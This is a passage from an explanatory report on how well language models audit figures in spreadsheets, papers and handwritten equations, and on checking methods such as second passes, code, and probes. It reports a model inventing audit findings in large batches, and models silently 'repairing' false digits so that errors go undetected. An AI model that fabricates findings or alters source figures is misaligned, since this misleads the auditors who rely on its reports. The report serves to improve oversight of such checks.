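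Larger documents are harder to check. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the best of 20 models found all 12 errors in a simple spreadsheet. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used 100 faulty business workbooks, with an average of 21 sheets, and let the models run code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the affected cells on average but fully repaired only 12 of the workbooks. When the fault was a mismatch of units, it corrected 45% of the cells.

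Models can do even worse when they check many documents at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed statements and absurd sentences in academic papers. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of them when it checked one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it invented findings instead.

All of these models were available by mid-2026, so newer ones may miss fewer errors. None of the studies wrote the same error in different notations, so they don't show how much notation affects checking. Panda came closest, by changing how the planted figures were rounded. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 of these errors with no false alarms. When Panda rounded the planted figures like the rest,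 the model found 79% of the errors, so some of its earlier success came from how the numerals looked rather than from the amounts.

### When a model corrects the figure it should report

A model that reads figures from a scan or photograph can also hide an error before the check begins. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) tested whether models transcribe the digits on the page or the ones that would make the arithmetic correct. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from people's recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits each image contained. If a model transcribes this example as the correct equation, 37 × 9 = 333, they call the change a repair.

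Some repairs happen by chance, because models sometimes misread a 5 as a 3. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimated how many repairs each model's ordinary misreadings would produce. In their main test, ten open models made 431 repairs, compared with about 42 expected by chance. Repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of their readings of false equations. The rate was 3.4% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, both clearly above chance. GPT-6.1 Sol made too few repairs for the test to be conclusive.

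When copying false handwritten equations, the models sometimes calculated a digit instead of copying it, even though they could often read the one on the page. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked only for that digit, the surrounding arithmetic influenced the answer much less. In one test, the models had to give the digit first and then the whole equation. In up to 13.7% of replies, a model reported the written digit correctly and then changed it in the equation to fit the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the false equations as typed text, no model corrected more than 0.7% of them.

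If a model corrects an error while transcribing it, any check that relies on the transcription will miss that error. For example, if a page gives the wrong answer to 37 × 9 and the model transcribes it as 333, a program will compute 333 and accept the answer. Ordinary misreadings are less dangerous. If the model misreads a correct 333 as 338, the program reports a mismatch, and someone can look at the page. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimate that if 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, such repairs would let between 2 and 16 of them pass as correct.

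These rates come from clean images of single equations, and the effect was weaker when the images resembled poor scans. On photographs of longer handwritten solutions, the models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. The researchers could not estimate how many of these were ordinary misreadings.

No remedy worked well. Telling the models to copy exactly what was written reduced repairs in all ten, but six still made clearly more repairs than their misreadings would explain. Showing each symbol separately reduced repairs further, but the models then transcribed far fewer true equations correctly, because they no longer had the context that helps them read untidy digits. Four specialist programs for reading handwritten mathematics made only 3 repairs in 1,600 readings. An auditor could run one of these programs alongside a model and check the page wherever the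 two transcriptions differ.

### What does a second pass catch?

Suppose a model compares 200 figures with their limits and is right 94% of the time, roughly GPT-4.1's accuracy with mixed notations. It will make about 200 × 0.06 = 12 errors. The chance that it makes none is 0.94²⁰⁰, or about four in a million. For a 90% chance of making no errors, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

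One precaution is to run the check twice and have a person look at every case where the answers differ. This won't catch errors that the model repeats in both runs.

| Errors in the first pass | Wrong both times | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| All recur | 12 | 0 |
| Half recur and half are random | about 6 | about 12 |
| All are random | about 1 | about 23 |

The person never sees the cases in the middle column. Judging by Kelly and colleagues' scores, each of their 18 models was more likely than not to repeat a wrong answer when it saw the same question again, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost always did.

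Checking figures a second time in another notation can expose some of these errors. A model that ignores exponents will keep choosing 580 as larger than 5.9 × 10², but ignoring exponents would not make it choose 580 over 590. Kelly and colleagues' variants suggest that this approach is sound, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its group. But the variants changed wording and pictures, not the notation of numbers, so it is unknown how many errors a change of notation would catch.

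The model also has to be accurate in the other notation. If it were right only 80% of the time in that notation, and its errors in the two notations were independent, the answers would differ in about 47 of the 200 cases, and the original answer would be correct in about 38 of those.

Using a different model for the second pass does not fully solve the problem either, because models often fail on the same questions. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models can also share a fault in the software around them. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports a check of 220 company filings for which four models had all recorded no financial threshold. Sixteen of the filings contained one, and a rule in the shared software had caused all 16 omissions.

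Requiring several models to agree can also leave people with most of the checking. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested four AI tools on 60 prescriptions for children in two languages. All four tools were right in both languages on only 23 of the prescriptions.

### Which errors remain when code does the sums?

Code removes nearly all errors of calculation, but it works with whatever numbers the model supplies. Suppose a rule applies to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer reports one run in two stages:

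9.7 × 10²⁵ + 4.1 × 10²⁴ = 1.011 × 10²⁶.

The total is just over the limit. If the model misreads the second exponent as 23, the code will correctly calculate

9.7 × 10²⁵ + 4.1 × 10²³ = 9.741 × 10²⁵,

which is under it.

Misreading a separator or unit, or repairing a digit, has the same effect. The model may also omit a figure or, as *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes, copy one from the wrong row or column. Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewing system uses code to check numerical claims, but missed 20% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers.

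Code can also test the wrong thing. Panda wrote a program that checked 15 relationships between figures in the accounts. It raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the planted errors, because they broke none of those relationships. With 30 relationships it found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Fixed rules work better when the relationship is exact. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes one such test, GRIM, which checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, for example, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right.

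The most useful precaution is to separate reading from calculating. The model should copy each numeral exactly as it appears and record its unit, decimal convention and place in the document. A program can then convert the figures to one notation and unit before comparing or adding them. A person can also check the model's record.

The program can also confirm that each copied numeral occurs at the stated place. In typed documents, this catches invented and altered figures, but not a real figure from the wrong row. Matching has to allow for harmless differences. *From Prompt to Variable* cites a test in which 50.6% of models' quotations matched the source exactly, but 95.6% matched after the researcher ignored spacing, typography and capital letters. Numerals need a stricter rule, because 1,234 and 1.234 differ only in punctuation.

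Before relying on a model, users should test it on their own kind of document. They can plant errors in some copies, leave others correct, and write the same cases in every notation their documents use. The planted figures should look like the others, as Panda's experience with rounding shows. If accuracy falls in one notation, the program should convert that notation before the model compares any figures. Good results in every notation would be reassuring but would not rule out errors that all the versions share.

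People should check a sample of the model's work, including as many cases near a limit as they can. Small errors can change the verdict only in those cases, and models are least reliable when comparing close numbers. But a misread unit can change a figure by a factor of 1,000, which can change the verdict even when the correct figure is far from a limit, so the sample should also include cases chosen at random. If a person checks 60 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, since a model with that error rate would get all 60 right about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

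Models are most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gave a model a calculator and asked it to audit networks that make clinical predictions. The model designed and carried out the search by itself, but once a person knew what kind of problem to look for, a few lines of code worked as well. So once a model has found a kind of error, its users can write a program to check for it. When the figures matter, a model's report that it found no errors is worth little unless its users know how many errors it misses in similar documents.

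### Could a probe serve as a check?

In Yuchi and colleagues' experiment, classifiers trained on the models' hidden states identified the larger number far more often than the models' own answers did. A checking system could run such a classifier alongside the model and send the cases where they disagree to a person. If the model were right 94% of the time and the classifier 96%, and their errors were independent, they would disagree in about 19 of 200 cases and both be wrong in fewer than one. The classifier would be right in about 12 of those 19, so a disagreement would justify checking the figures but not accepting the classifier's answer.

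The classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent of the model's, because the classifier depends on the model's reading of the numerals. If the model misreads the separator in a German dose limit of 4.359 units, its hidden states will probably record the wrong quantity, and the classifier and the model will then agree on the wrong answer. Fine-tuning the model on the task would also leave fewer disagreements to find. The classifier would need testing on the documents it is meant to check, since Yuchi and colleagues' magnitude probes did much worse on real scientific papers. No study seems to have tried this, and outsiders cannot do it with models whose hidden states are private.

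The model can often read the digit that it changes, so repaired digits might be a better target. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama looked for the written digit inside four models with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. The digit became readable only 62% to 87% of the way through the network, and by the last layer the surrounding arithmetic had shifted the probabilities towards the expected digit. The lens therefore gave no early reading of the written digit to compare with the final answer, although a trained probe might.

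Asking the model separately for a single digit is simpler and doesn't require access to hidden states. The answer is more likely than the full transcription to match the page, so a conflict between the two can reveal a repair. This is practical only for a few digits per page, because the models lost their place when they went through whole equations one symbol at a time. The checker would also have to choose those digits at random, because a repaired equation shows no sign of an error.
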